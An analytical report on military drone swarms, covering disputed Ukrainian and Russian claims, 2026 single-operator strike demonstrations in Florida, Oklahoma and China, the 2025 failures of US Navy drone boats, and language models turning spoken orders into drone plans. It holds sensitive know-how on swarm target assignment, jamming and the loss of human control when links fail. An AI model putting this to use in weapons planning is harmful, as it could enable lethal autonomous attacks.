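### Whether drones need to cooperate at all

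Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, calls swarms "completely overrated" and says they make a good science fiction story. His company wants to enable vast numbers of drones to fly and find targets on their own, and he thinks a focus on swarms distracts from that broader development. The company also sells software for individual drones, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Swarmer has in the opposite one.

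His view is reasonable if the hardest part of a mission is getting each drone to the target through jamming. Drones that cannot do this alone will not do much better as a group. Those that can may need little coordination, because an operator could give each one a separate area or target before launch.

Cooperation becomes more useful when drones have to choose among targets they find on the way. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random and always hit, they will hit about 6.5 different targets on average, because some will pick the same one. If they divide the targets between them, they will hit all ten. Without cooperation, it would take about 22 drones to hit nine different targets on average. But even a simple rule fixed before launch can prevent much of this duplication, so drones don't necessarily have to coordinate with one another in flight.

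Chulyk estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted, night-capable FPV drone with automatic target capture, where the pilot selects a target and software keeps the drone on it during the approach, costs about $700. Leaving aside the cost of pilots, the swarming drone would have to be roughly three to four times as effective to justify its price.

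Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in difficult missions. The Fourth Law's Maksym Savanevskyi prefers to add automatic capture to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times more effective. If both claims are right and Sine's simpler drones lack automatic capture, 2.5 to 5 drones with it could do the work of ten without it. They would cost $1,750 to $3,500, about the price of the one swarming drone. This comparison is rough because the two companies probably had different missions in mind, but it suggests that the main advantage of swarming drones is needing fewer pilots rather than saving money.

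Ukrainian officials are hopeful about swarms but say they are at an early stage. Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, said in May 2026 that Ukraine's swarm projects were "not yet large-scale" and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were being tested and much about them was still secret. RUSI finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, though live-fire trials have demonstrated them to some extent.

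Ukraine has still made some progress. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, announced that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of the year. The use of a scout drone with two bombers, reported that September, arguably met this goal on a very small scale. Larger operations could have been kept secret, but that possibility is not evidence that they happened.

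Large attacks are also poor evidence of swarming. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow part of the front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. The number of drones does not show whether they cooperated or how many pilots were involved. Ukraine spent 18 months preparing Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack with 117 FPV drones on air bases deep inside Russia. Militarnyi attributes the operation's success to planning, deception and logistics, and says the drones did not act as a collective.

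### Russian claims

Russia's V2U drones divide targets according to the colours on their wings, an example of a simple rule that can replace negotiation between drones. Because each drone apparently follows the one ahead by sight, jamming the radio links should not upset their order. Smoke, cloud or a sharp turn might, and the risk grows with the number of drones in the line. If each following drone has a 5% chance of losing sight of the one ahead, a line of three keeps its order in 90% of attacks and a line of ten in only 63%. There are no public figures on how often drones lose sight of the one ahead, or how often a following drone has successfully taken over a missed target.

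The Russian defence ministry makes a far more ambitious claim for the Geran-2, a long-range attack drone based on Iran's Shahed. In July 2026, the state news agency TASS quoted an article in the ministry's journal *Military Thought* about "autonomous swarm groups" in which AI assigns drones to scouting, decoy and attack roles. The article says that in February, groups of 20 to 30 drones overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400%. It also says that AI in general makes drone operations 40 to 60% more effective. TASS gave no method, location or data for either claim.

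Taken literally, an overload of 300 to 400% means the defenders faced four to five times as many drones as they could handle. With 20 to 30 drones in the air, that would mean they could handle between four and eight at once. This is plausible for a few air-defence teams in one place. But any 30 drones arriving together would have overloaded them as much, with or without AI, so the figure is not evidence that the Gerans coordinated.

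A simpler explanation, from Militarnyi, is that Russia overloads defences by building thousands of these drones a month and mixing armed ones with decoys on different routes and at different heights. Defenders then have to spend time and ammunition even on drones without warheads. There is no public evidence that hundreds of drones choose targets together or reorganise after losses. Some decoys may relay communications during a raid, which could become a step towards real coordination.

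Kupriienko says his company has seen systematic Russian attempts at such coordination, with Shaheds and with smaller drones. He worries that Russia will scale up quickly once it finds a method that works, though he benefits commercially if Ukraine and its allies take that danger seriously. Flight data or recovered software would be more convincing evidence if it showed that a Geran changed its target or role after another drone was shot down.

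## Demonstrations by manufacturers and armed forces in 2026

Three demonstrations were publicised in the first half of 2026: a strike with live warheads in Florida, a flight of mixed aircraft in Oklahoma and a strike shown on Chinese state television. The organisers said all three succeeded, but did not say in their announcements how many attempts it took. The demonstrations could have supplied data that Ukraine's companies and units have not. A test range should be a better place than a battlefield to measure how well one person can command armed drones, because the organisers know where every target is, can record every flight and can repeat the test.

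### Three armed drones in Florida

In January 2026, one operator at Camp Blanding, a military training site in Florida, sent three small armed drones against three targets at almost the same time. A defence official told the news site DefenseScoop (2026) that this was the "first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil", meaning the first to use real weapons. Auterion supplied its Nemyx software, and Kraken Kinetics supplied warheads designed to pierce heavy armour.

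Hambling (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, a Forbes article, that the operator clicked on each target and the drones did the rest. A person therefore decided what to attack, and the software did not have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The software flew the drones to the targets, kept them apart and guided them in the final seconds.

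Published accounts of the test differ on its date and on the number and types of drones. The Pentagon's footage is dated 8 January, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* puts the test on 13 January. That is the date on Auterion's press release and probably the day of the announcement. OODA Loop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* mentions four drones, only some of them with explosives, so a fourth may have flown unarmed. The official spoke of three types of drone, while Hambling names a single model, the SLM-10.

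Who operated the drones is also unclear. The copy of the press release in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) says that American service members "conducted" the operation, but the version on the company's own site (Auterion, 2026) says they "observed" it. If the operator was a company engineer who had used the software for months, the demonstration would be a poor guide to how a newly trained soldier would manage. OFFSET has the same limitation, because both of its commanders were developers of the system they tested.

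Auterion calls the setting "contested" and says the test "validated" the idea of one operator destroying several targets, but its release doesn't mention any jamming or anyone shooting at the drones. At least one target was an inflatable tank, which can show whether a drone reaches its target but not whether the warhead would have stopped a real tank. Auterion also did not compare the result with three pilots flying one drone each, so the test shows that Nemyx can reduce the number of pilots needed, but not that it attacks faster or more accurately than they would.

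### How Nemyx assigns targets

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, explained the method to Hambling. An attack runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator marks the targets and a central planning program organises the attack. Once the drones are on their way, this program only monitors them.
2. Each drone runs its own copy of Nemyx. It tells the others where it is and which target it is heading for, and sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that it is still working.
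3. The drones divide the targets among themselves in order of priority.
4. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target.
5. If all communication fails, each drone still tries to hit the target it has.

The Florida test had three armed drones and three targets, so there was no spare drone to take over a target. A replacement would have had to abandon its own target, presumably the least important one. Nobody reported losing a drone, so the drones probably never used the takeover function.

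Jamming could also cause errors, because a missing heartbeat may mean that a drone has crashed or only that its radio has lost contact. If only the radio is lost, the drone carries on towards its target while another heads there to replace it, and the two may attack the same vehicle. That wastes a drone but is better than leaving the most important target untouched.

Like Swarmer's founder, Meier says the links between the drones are hard to jam. He says this is because the drones are close together, which is partly right. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and the next drone is 100 metres away, with equally strong transmitters, the neighbour's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger (100²), and a jammer needs 10,000 times the power to drown it out. But the signal from a jammer beside the target also gets stronger as the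 drones approach. It is 100 times stronger at 500 metres than at 5 kilometres, so the drones lose much of their advantage just before they strike.

The last step in the list has the most serious consequences for human control. Meier says that the operator can arm and disarm the whole swarm at will, but an order to disarm can only reach a drone that still has a link. The SLM-10 has a range of 25 kilometres and a flight time of 20 minutes, which implies an average speed of about 75 km/h. If a drone lost all contact 10 kilometres from its target, it would fly on for about eight minutes. A person would have chosen the target, but nobody could call the drone off if, for example, an ambulance stopped beside the target.

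### The forecasts for Ukraine and the US forces

Nemyx had already been used with more drones. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) describes a US Army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 where 20 small quadcopters flew as a group and an operator marked four vehicles for attack. A month later in Munich, the software coordinated ten drones from three manufacturers. Meier says its architecture can support hundreds, but the largest group he mentioned to Hambling had 22 drones.

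In January, Hambling expected that Nemyx might first be used in combat in Ukraine within a few months, and Meier thought US forces might deploy it by the end of 2026. By mid-November, there seemed to be no public report of either. Ukraine may have been using it in secret, and US forces still had a few weeks to deploy it within Meier's forecast.

The forecast closest to being fulfilled concerns an order for drones. Auterion told the defence publisher Janes in April that thousands of drones it planned to build with the Ukrainian company Airlogix "will be able to use" Nemyx. Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports that production has since started in Germany. Production does not mean that units will fly these drones in groups, nor did Swarmer's licences.

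Auterion's reported success in Ukraine is with single drones, which choose their aim points individually and do not need Nemyx. The company says it has shipped more than 30,000 of its Skynode guidance kits there, and Hambling writes that drones carrying them destroy Russian vehicles every day. The product page *Introducing Nemyx* lists only the Florida test under "Proven Performance".

Two months after the test, the Pentagon wrote in a call for proposals that the United States lacked both "the inventory and the doctrine" to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, 2026). *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army held another live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes in November, this time in Germany, and was still evaluating options for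 future formations.

### Oklahoma: a relay aircraft and several Hornets

The American company Shield AI set out to make two very different aircraft work together. Its V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically and can hover. The Hornet, from the European company Destinus, is a fast drone that serves as a test aircraft for a planned cruise missile, the Ruta. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew both.

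Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes a campaign in three stages. In the first, engineers in Spain fitted the software to the Hornet in less than two months and checked that the aircraft could fly simple circuits and respect geofences. The second stage was a week of flights with the V-BAT and several Hornets. It appears to include the flight that Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes, since the aircraft and their roles match. The third stage, again in Spain, ended with a Hornet diving on command at a target an operator had picked.

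In the second stage, the crew loaded the plans before launch. The V-BAT then passed messages between the ground station and the Hornets. When the V-BAT sent a new target location, a Hornet worked out a low route that followed the terrain and avoided threats that had appeared since take-off. Nobody had to redraw the route by hand. Several Hornets also timed their approaches so they could attack together from different directions.

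This is more than the drones in a light show can do, and it would have helped NASA's pilots, who had to plan each new leg themselves. Shield AI describes only a drone that received a new target location and replanned its own route, though "reassigning targets" could also mean that drones redistributed targets among themselves. Operators defined the targets and decided whether to attack.

The company nevertheless writes that its operators stayed "on the loop". That term does not fit the attack, which needed a person's decision. Perhaps the operators approved attacks but only supervised the flying. That would be a sensible division, but "on the loop" would describe only the flying.

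Shield AI doesn't give the number of Hornets, the number of flights or how often an update arrived late. It writes of "contested airspace" but does not report that anyone jammed the links. The relay is a possible source of common-cause failure. If every Hornet is beyond the ground station's range and connected only through the V-BAT, losing the V-BAT leaves none of them able to get permission to attack. A useful second test would switch off the relay halfway through the mission to see what the Hornets do.

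Some press reports claimed more than Shield AI did. The company calls the work a beginning and says that the next step is putting Hivemind on the Ruta. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) concludes that such operations are "ready to deploy today". The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, citing Defence Blog, adds that the V-BAT kept relaying orders while enemy jammers tried to block the signal, and that Hivemind redistributed targets with no human involved. Neither detail is in Shield AI's account. RBC-Ukraine also credits the developers with predicting the end of one operator per drone, in terms that closely resemble Defence Blog's own closing comment.

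### Atlas: one command vehicle among three

The claim made for China's Atlas system is the boldest of the three, because its software is said to have found the target as well as hit it. On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed what its *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) calls the first full demonstration. The organisers placed three similar-looking targets on a test range. Atlas reportedly scouted the area, identified the command vehicle among them and sent drones to strike it.

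The 79-second film shows a truck launching drones, an operator at work, screens, and a drone hitting the target. During the attack, an engineer, Zhang Wei, says that the swarm has identified the command vehicle by itself and that "we" will now carry out an autonomous strike. A person may therefore have started the attack after seeing what the software had chosen, but the film does not make clear whether Atlas needed a person's approval.

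A system that picked one of the three targets at random would be right a third of the time, so one correct choice is weak evidence that Atlas can recognise a command vehicle. Three correct choices in a row would have only a 1 in 27 chance of happening by luck, provided the organisers moved the vehicles between trials. The organisers would also need to say what Atlas knew beforehand. If engineers had trained the software on pictures of the same vehicle on the same range, recognising it would be far easier than finding an unfamiliar one under camouflage netting. Some trials should also contain no command vehicle, to check whether the system attacks the likeliest candidate even when it should attack none.

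One launch truck can carry 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so emptying it takes about two minutes and twenty seconds. According to CCTV, a single operator can control up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. The film's description lists shots of drones in flight and an animation of a swarm, but it includes no count of the real drones in the air and no statement that one person commanded 96 of them during the strike.

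If two trucks did launch all 96 drones together, the operator would hardly have time to approve each attack. Checking 96 targets at ten seconds each would take 16 minutes, but the last drone would be airborne in less than two and a half minutes. The operator would have to approve whole groups or let the software decide. Atlas can also carry scouting and jamming drones, which would reduce the number of attacks to approve, but CCTV does not explain how the operator would divide up the work.

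SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state, and that nobody has independently verified it. This is no reason to think the film is fake, since the launch truck had already appeared at an air show in Zhuhai in 2024 and American programmes have demonstrated most of the individual functions. But the only evidence that Atlas can recognise the right target is one edited film from an organisation with an interest in impressing foreign armies.

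### What one success can prove

| | Nemyx, Florida | Hivemind, Oklahoma | Atlas, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | Three targets hit almost together | Synchronised approach, new route in flight | One of three similar targets hit |
| Drones | Three armed, perhaps a fourth unarmed | V-BAT and several Hornets | Number in the air not given |
| Attempts and failures | Not given | Not given | Not given |
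| Jamming | "Contested", without details | "Contested", without details | Not mentioned |
| Who chose the target | Operator | Operator | Software, according to CCTV |
| Who reported it | Pentagon and Auterion | Shield AI | State television |

The single success in Florida showed that one person can direct three armed drones at three targets, and that the software can keep the drones apart on the way. Many people had doubted that this was possible.

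A single successful demonstration gives almost no information about how often the function works, because a system that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of succeeding on the day of the test. The three hits in Florida count as only one trial of the shared software and network.

Demonstration films are even harder to judge when the number of attempts is unreported. If a system works 30% of the time and the team tries it five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the team needs only one success to make a film. A viewer can't distinguish that system from one that works every time, so the number of attempts matters more than any other missing figure.

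Swarm Aero (2026), a Californian company, announced that its Legion software let one operator direct a mix of air and sea vehicles at a US Navy experiment in Florida, with "100%" hits in live fire. Unlike most companies, it also gave the count, which was three out of three. Three shots are too few to establish a high hit rate. Even if they were independent, a system with a true hit rate of only 37% would score three out of three in about one in 20 such tests.

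Manufacturers now routinely claim that one operator can control several drones. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system designed to let one person control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Israel's Aeronautics says it has also demonstrated single-operator control, according to *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* in the same magazine.

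The advertised numbers have also grown very large. A caption in the Air National Guard's *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* credits companies at a Kansas range with showing how one operator can coordinate "up to 1,000" small drones, but it is unclear how many actually flew. Swarm Defense (2026), a company that grew out of a drone-show business, claims thousands. Its drone-show experience is real, but light shows don't involve an enemy or require anyone to choose targets.

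### Demonstrations as a step in development

Demonstrations are still useful, because engineers need to know whether a function works at all before they spend money finding out how often it fails. In a live test, they must also solve problems they can skip in a simulator, such as fitting new radios or satisfying a range safety officer. Meier sees the customer's willingness to put live warheads on the drones as a "historic level of trust", and he has a point, because the Pentagon is unlikely to have allowed it without some evidence that the drones would not turn back towards the crew.

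Shield AI's earlier work on the V-BAT shows how a demonstration can lead to further development. Many American drones have performed badly in Ukraine, but Fortune (2025) reports that the V-BAT passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. The company says the drone then flew more than 35 missions there in 2025. However, these results are for a V-BAT flying its own missions, and they provide little evidence about whether its link to a group of Hornets would survive the same jamming.

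Some of the gaps are also not the manufacturers' fault. Equipment that jams drones can disrupt mobile phone networks and the guidance of passenger aircraft, so the US military can test it only in very particular circumstances (Defense One, 2026). A company may therefore have to leave jamming out of a demonstration in Florida, but it should then avoid calling the setting "contested".

Problems arise when companies use a demonstration to predict service dates. In 2023, Shield AI flew three V-BATs as a team over simulated wildfires, announced that the capability would reach users in 2024, and expected the size of the team to double every year (Shield AI, 2023). At that rate, the team would have had 24 aircraft by 2026, but the company describes "a small team" in its account of the flights with the Hornets.

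The Florida strike was an early preview of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that brings companies and military units together at regular events called Crucibles. It aims to deliver complete packages of drones, software and tactics that are ready for units within 90 days. For the June event, again at Camp Blanding, each group had to fly at least four drones at once. The organisers also wanted drones from several makers to work together, without satellite navigation and under electronic attack. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received 133 proposals and chose 25 companies, including Auterion and Shield AI, some to demonstrate and some only to observe. No results appear to be public.

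Two of the programme's desired features will be hard to test. The first is "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command". A system can score well on a count of interventions because its operator failed to notice a problem, so testers would also have to count the times the operator should have stepped in but did not. The second is letting operators change, during a mission, how certain the software must be before it labels something a target. At a lower threshold, the software finds more tanks but also mislabels more tractors as targets, so an error rate measured at one setting is a poor guide to the rate at another.

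A separate Pentagon purchase, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, tests drones in a more informative way. In its first round, in February 2026, troops and officials at Fort Benning in Georgia evaluated drones from more than two dozen makers and published the scores. The British firm Skycutter won with 99.3 points, about 12 ahead of the runner-up, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That round tested drones one at a time, but Swarm Defense says the third and fourth rounds will require operators to control several at once. Companies that now advertise one operator for hundreds of drones may then have to demonstrate this under the same conditions as their competitors.

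## US Navy tests of grouped drone boats: failures in 2025

Company accounts of swarm demonstrations usually leave out failed attempts. Three failures in US Navy tests became public in 2025 because journalists obtained an internal report and videos, and because a man was thrown into the water during one test. The software for these boats, like that for aerial drones, was meant to let a few people direct a group. Anduril, an American defence company, sells a command program called Lattice that can coordinate many uncrewed vehicles at once, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

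The US Navy was attempting a harder task than Ukraine, whose drone boats have badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's boats are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000. The United States wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. The Navy's main test vehicle was the GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), a five-metre speedboat from BlackSea Technologies.

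### A night of towing, a capsized boat and a collision

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and drifted among the other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from a Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside, summarising the same report, says "over a dozen" boats idled, so some of the 30 may have kept working or may not have been in the water yet.

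The second failure happened at 3:28 p.m. on 23 June in a harbour near the naval base at Port Hueneme, California. The fullest account is in an extract from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support boats were towing GARCs out to sea to test control software from two suppliers, Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris. The GARCs' engines were in neutral, and the software was supposed to stay off until they were well away from land. Then an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of them a message, which released the safety lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode.

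That boat ran L3Harris's software, which required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects. It was still tied to the towboat, so it could not obey the rule unless the rope was longer than that. It lurched forward, repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and swung from one side of the towboat to the other until the towboat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Then it turned back and headed for the towboat at speed, contrary to the 80-metre rule. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. He escaped serious injury. The incident lasted three minutes.

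In July, two boats collided during a test off California meant to show the Pentagon's best drone boats. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was BlackSea's GARC and the other was made by its rival Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and checked them with two sources and against the number on the GARC's hull. The moving boat was probably the GARC, since a later Reuters report, carried in NDTV's *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran*, describes a GARC colliding with another boat at speed. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave and rode up.

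| | May | 23 June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 30 in the launch, over a dozen idled | One GARC under tow | One from BlackSea, one from Saronic |
| Control software | Anduril's Lattice | L3Harris | Not identified |
| Stated cause | Software fault (Anduril) | Mistaken command from the dock | Software failures and human error (unnamed source) |
| Reported repair | Software corrected before testing resumed | Physical button, clearer display of the boat's mode | None |

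### Between the order and the engine

An order to a drone boat can pass through products from several companies. The operator tells the command software what the group should do, and the software works out each boat's task and sends it as a message. The boat's control software checks the message and, if it is valid, sets the engine and rudder. The Navy has kept these parts separate so that it can change suppliers. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes a second type of small boat with standard interfaces for other companies' software, and says that government and industry are developing autonomy software for the fleet.

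The interface between command software and boat is a weak point because each side can work in its own maker's tests but fail when connected to the other. Suppose the software sends speeds in knots and the boat treats them as metres per second. The boat would treat an order for 20 knots as 20 metres per second, or about 39 knots. If its limit is 35 knots, it would reject the message and idle. It would accept an order for 10 knots but travel at about 19. The check therefore misses wrong values that are within the boat's limits. The fault in May may have been different, but the boats also rejected the message and idled.

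Idling after an invalid message is a sensible fallback for a single boat, because the boat stays afloat, unlike a small aircraft with its motors off, and a support crew can fetch it. But when one program commands the whole group, a mistake in it is a common-cause failure that idles many boats at once, with only a few people to retrieve them. If two support boats each needed an hour and a half to tow in one drone boat and return, retrieving 14 would take ten and a half hours.

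The July test shows another problem with this fallback: a stopped boat is an obstacle to the others. They can avoid it only if they detect it with their own sensors or receive its position over the network. If they depend on the network, a software fault that stops a boat may also stop its position reports. People could hardly have intervened in time, because a boat at 30 knots covers 80 metres in about five seconds and the officials were busy with the stalled boat. NASA's pilots had a similar difficulty in the simulator when a second aircraft needed attention while they were dealing with the first.

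In June, by contrast, the boat accepted a valid message, so checking the format could not have helped. The software would have needed to detect that the boat was under tow, or someone on the water would have needed a way to stop it, and the towboat's captain had no way to do so.

### Software faults and human mistakes

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents resulted from software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. In July, a software fault caused the first boat to stall, but nobody has explained publicly why the second boat failed to avoid it, or whether someone should have halted the test.

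The Navy's information warfare command said that the boat in the June accident had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It would not confirm that the boat was a GARC, and the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the command to the operator on the dock. An L3Harris spokesperson told her that this operator did not work for the company.

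That matters for deciding who was to blame, but less for preventing another accident. People make mistakes, and here one wrong message was enough to release a lock that protected a crew a few metres from the boat. The drone boats now have a physical button that blocks such accidental commands, and they display their operating mode prominently. The Navy also paused the activity to review safety and added procedures, and the rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. The button should prevent the same mistake, but it is not obvious that the button or the display would help a towboat captain once the drone boat had started to move.

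In a follow-up report on the May test that the Journal saw, four sailors complained of continuous security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The boat in the June accident ran L3Harris's software, so that accident doesn't prove the sailors right. If the two accidents have a common cause, it is more likely to be the way the Navy and its suppliers prepared the tests than a fault in one company's product.

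### The replies

The Navy said that its personnel had handled the May exercise safely. When Reuters asked about June and July, the Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. By then, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The pause came after the July collision, but it could have been a response to the capsizing a month earlier, so it does not show that L3Harris's software was involved in the collision.

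Anduril gave the most detailed answer. According to Chomsky's summary in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company has more than 200 engineers running thousands of tests a year and admits that "we do fail … a lot". Anduril argues that large exercises are the right place to find faults because they combine systems that their makers built on different assumptions. It cites the boats as an example and says it fixed the fault before testing resumed. A columnist in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* agrees that Anduril is doing very well if failed tests are the worst criticism of it.

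This is a good argument about the software. A mismatch between two companies' products may appear only when someone connects them. Finding it in an exercise led to a night of towing, but in a war it could have left a dozen boats drifting in front of an enemy. However, a test should be set up so that a failure cannot hurt anyone, and the sailors had warned about that danger. Repairing the software also does not answer their complaint that the company had misguided them.

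Anduril also calls the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests. Those tests cover aircraft, interceptors and other products, so the total is weak evidence of how reliably the company can launch 30 boats. If it had run 5,000 tests in a year but only ten with large groups of boats, one failed launch would be 0.02% of all tests but 10% of the relevant ones. The real rate can't be worked out from press reports either, because journalists are more likely to hear about a collision than about a test without incident. Company demonstrations have the opposite bias.

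The warning came from sailors, and Anduril acknowledges that several boats had to be towed back to shore. The company suggested that competitors were behind the stories, and they may have been.

### Replicator and the boats' later record

The June test was part of Replicator, a $1 billion programme that the Pentagon started in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones, along with software to control them, by August 2025. DIU also ran a project called Autonomous Collaborative Teaming to develop command software for mixed fleets of uncrewed vehicles, and the Pentagon pursued this goal further in a later contest for orchestrator software. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline instead of thousands, according to the extract in Isegoria. Manson adds that at the time of the June test, its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, let alone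 expecting one to coordinate with other vehicles or carry out an attack plan. Boat production was already far ahead of the software. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month.

The boats could do simpler jobs even in the months when the tests were failing. A U.S. Navy photograph shows British patrol vessels practising defending themselves against GARCs in the Baltic on 12 June 2025, eleven days before the capsizing. By March 2026, GARCs had patrolled for more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles in the US campaign against Iran, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters. That is an average of about five knots, much slower than the high-speed run that ended in the collision. Reuters also cited a source who said another recent test in the Middle East had left a GARC inoperable. The spokesperson declined to discuss that test.

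Even 450 hours without a failure would be consistent with a failure about every 150 hours, by the same rule of three as for test missions. That rate would probably be acceptable for one boat on patrol. In a group of 30 boats, it would mean a breakdown every five hours on average, and someone would have to go out and recover the boat each time.

In July 2026, US forces used three of Saronic's Corsairs to strike an Iranian maintenance facility for ships and submarines (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). Commanders were willing to attack with a kind of boat that had been colliding in tests a year earlier. The strike is good evidence that the Corsair can reach a real target, but the three boats could have done this without coordinating, and each could have had its own operator.

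Anduril reported progress with its interfaces the same month. During a multinational exercise, its sensors reportedly detected an underwater drone repeatedly and passed the track to Lattice, and within seconds an operator saw it in the Navy's own command system, according to a company press release in Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). But this involved sending sensor reports to a person, whereas the failure in May involved sending commands to boats. A better test of the repair would be to launch 30 boats again and count how many commands they reject.

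## AI planners and language models in command

At Port Hueneme, one mistaken message from the dock set a drone boat moving. Such messages must follow a format the boat can read, so operators need training or an interface that writes the messages for them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could let people give orders in ordinary sentences instead. Several research groups tested this on groups of drones in 2025 and 2026, and the Pentagon is running a contest for software that does it. Besides rewriting orders, the models worked out the whole plan in some experiments and directed the drones until the mission ended in others.

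### Translating, proposing and directing

A model used as a translator turns an order into commands and adds nothing to it. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes a sample order from the contest's guidance, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which means in a slanting line. The person giving this order has already decided which boats should move and how.

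A model used as a planner takes a goal, such as searching a disaster area for survivors, and produces a plan for which drones to send where and in what order. A person approves or corrects the plan before take-off.

A model that directs the drones keeps giving orders during the mission. It receives their positions and camera images and can redirect them. Nobody approves individual steps, although a person may still be able to stop the mission.

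Official accounts don't always make clear which decisions the software makes. Breaking Defense reported that the narrator of the Pentagon's video of the Nemyx test in Florida said a leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion told the publication that a human operator had designated the targets.

Even translation is difficult when orders are spoken. Suppose speech recognition gets 98% of words right. A 15-word order would then arrive without an error only 74% of the time (0.98^15). Most errors would be harmless, but if four of the words are essential, such as a number, a direction or "not", about 8% of orders would have an error in at least one of them. Gunfire and engine noise would make errors more common. The system can repeat each order back before acting on it, but this takes a few seconds and helps only if the operator listens.

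### One order, step by step

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) turns a single sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire," into routes for one to five simulated drones.

1. A language model at the ground station works out what the drones should inspect. It has to guess whatever the operator left open, such as whether "the houses" includes barns.
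2. A model that can interpret images marks up to 15 points on an older aerial map. Each building gets one point, while a forest or a lake gets an even spread. The model may overlook a house or mark one that does not exist.
3. Ordinary software checks the points. It rejects answers in which several buildings lie along one axis of the map at equal distances, because this pattern suggests that the model made them up.
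4. The operator sees the points on the map before the drones leave and has a chance to spot a mistake.
5. A conventional planner shares out the points. It starts with the one farthest away and gives each to the drone whose round trip stays shortest.
6. The drones fly. Every 16 metres, a small image model estimates the probability that the picture shows flames or smoke, and the system reports pictures above a set threshold.

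The researchers stopped using a language model for step 5 after a failure in a prototype. There, the model wrote the code for that step, and one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. An operator who had checked the points on the map could easily have missed the error, because the map would still have looked right.

The narrow check in step 3 would miss a single invented house in an empty field, and it might reject a real row of evenly spaced houses on an east-west street.

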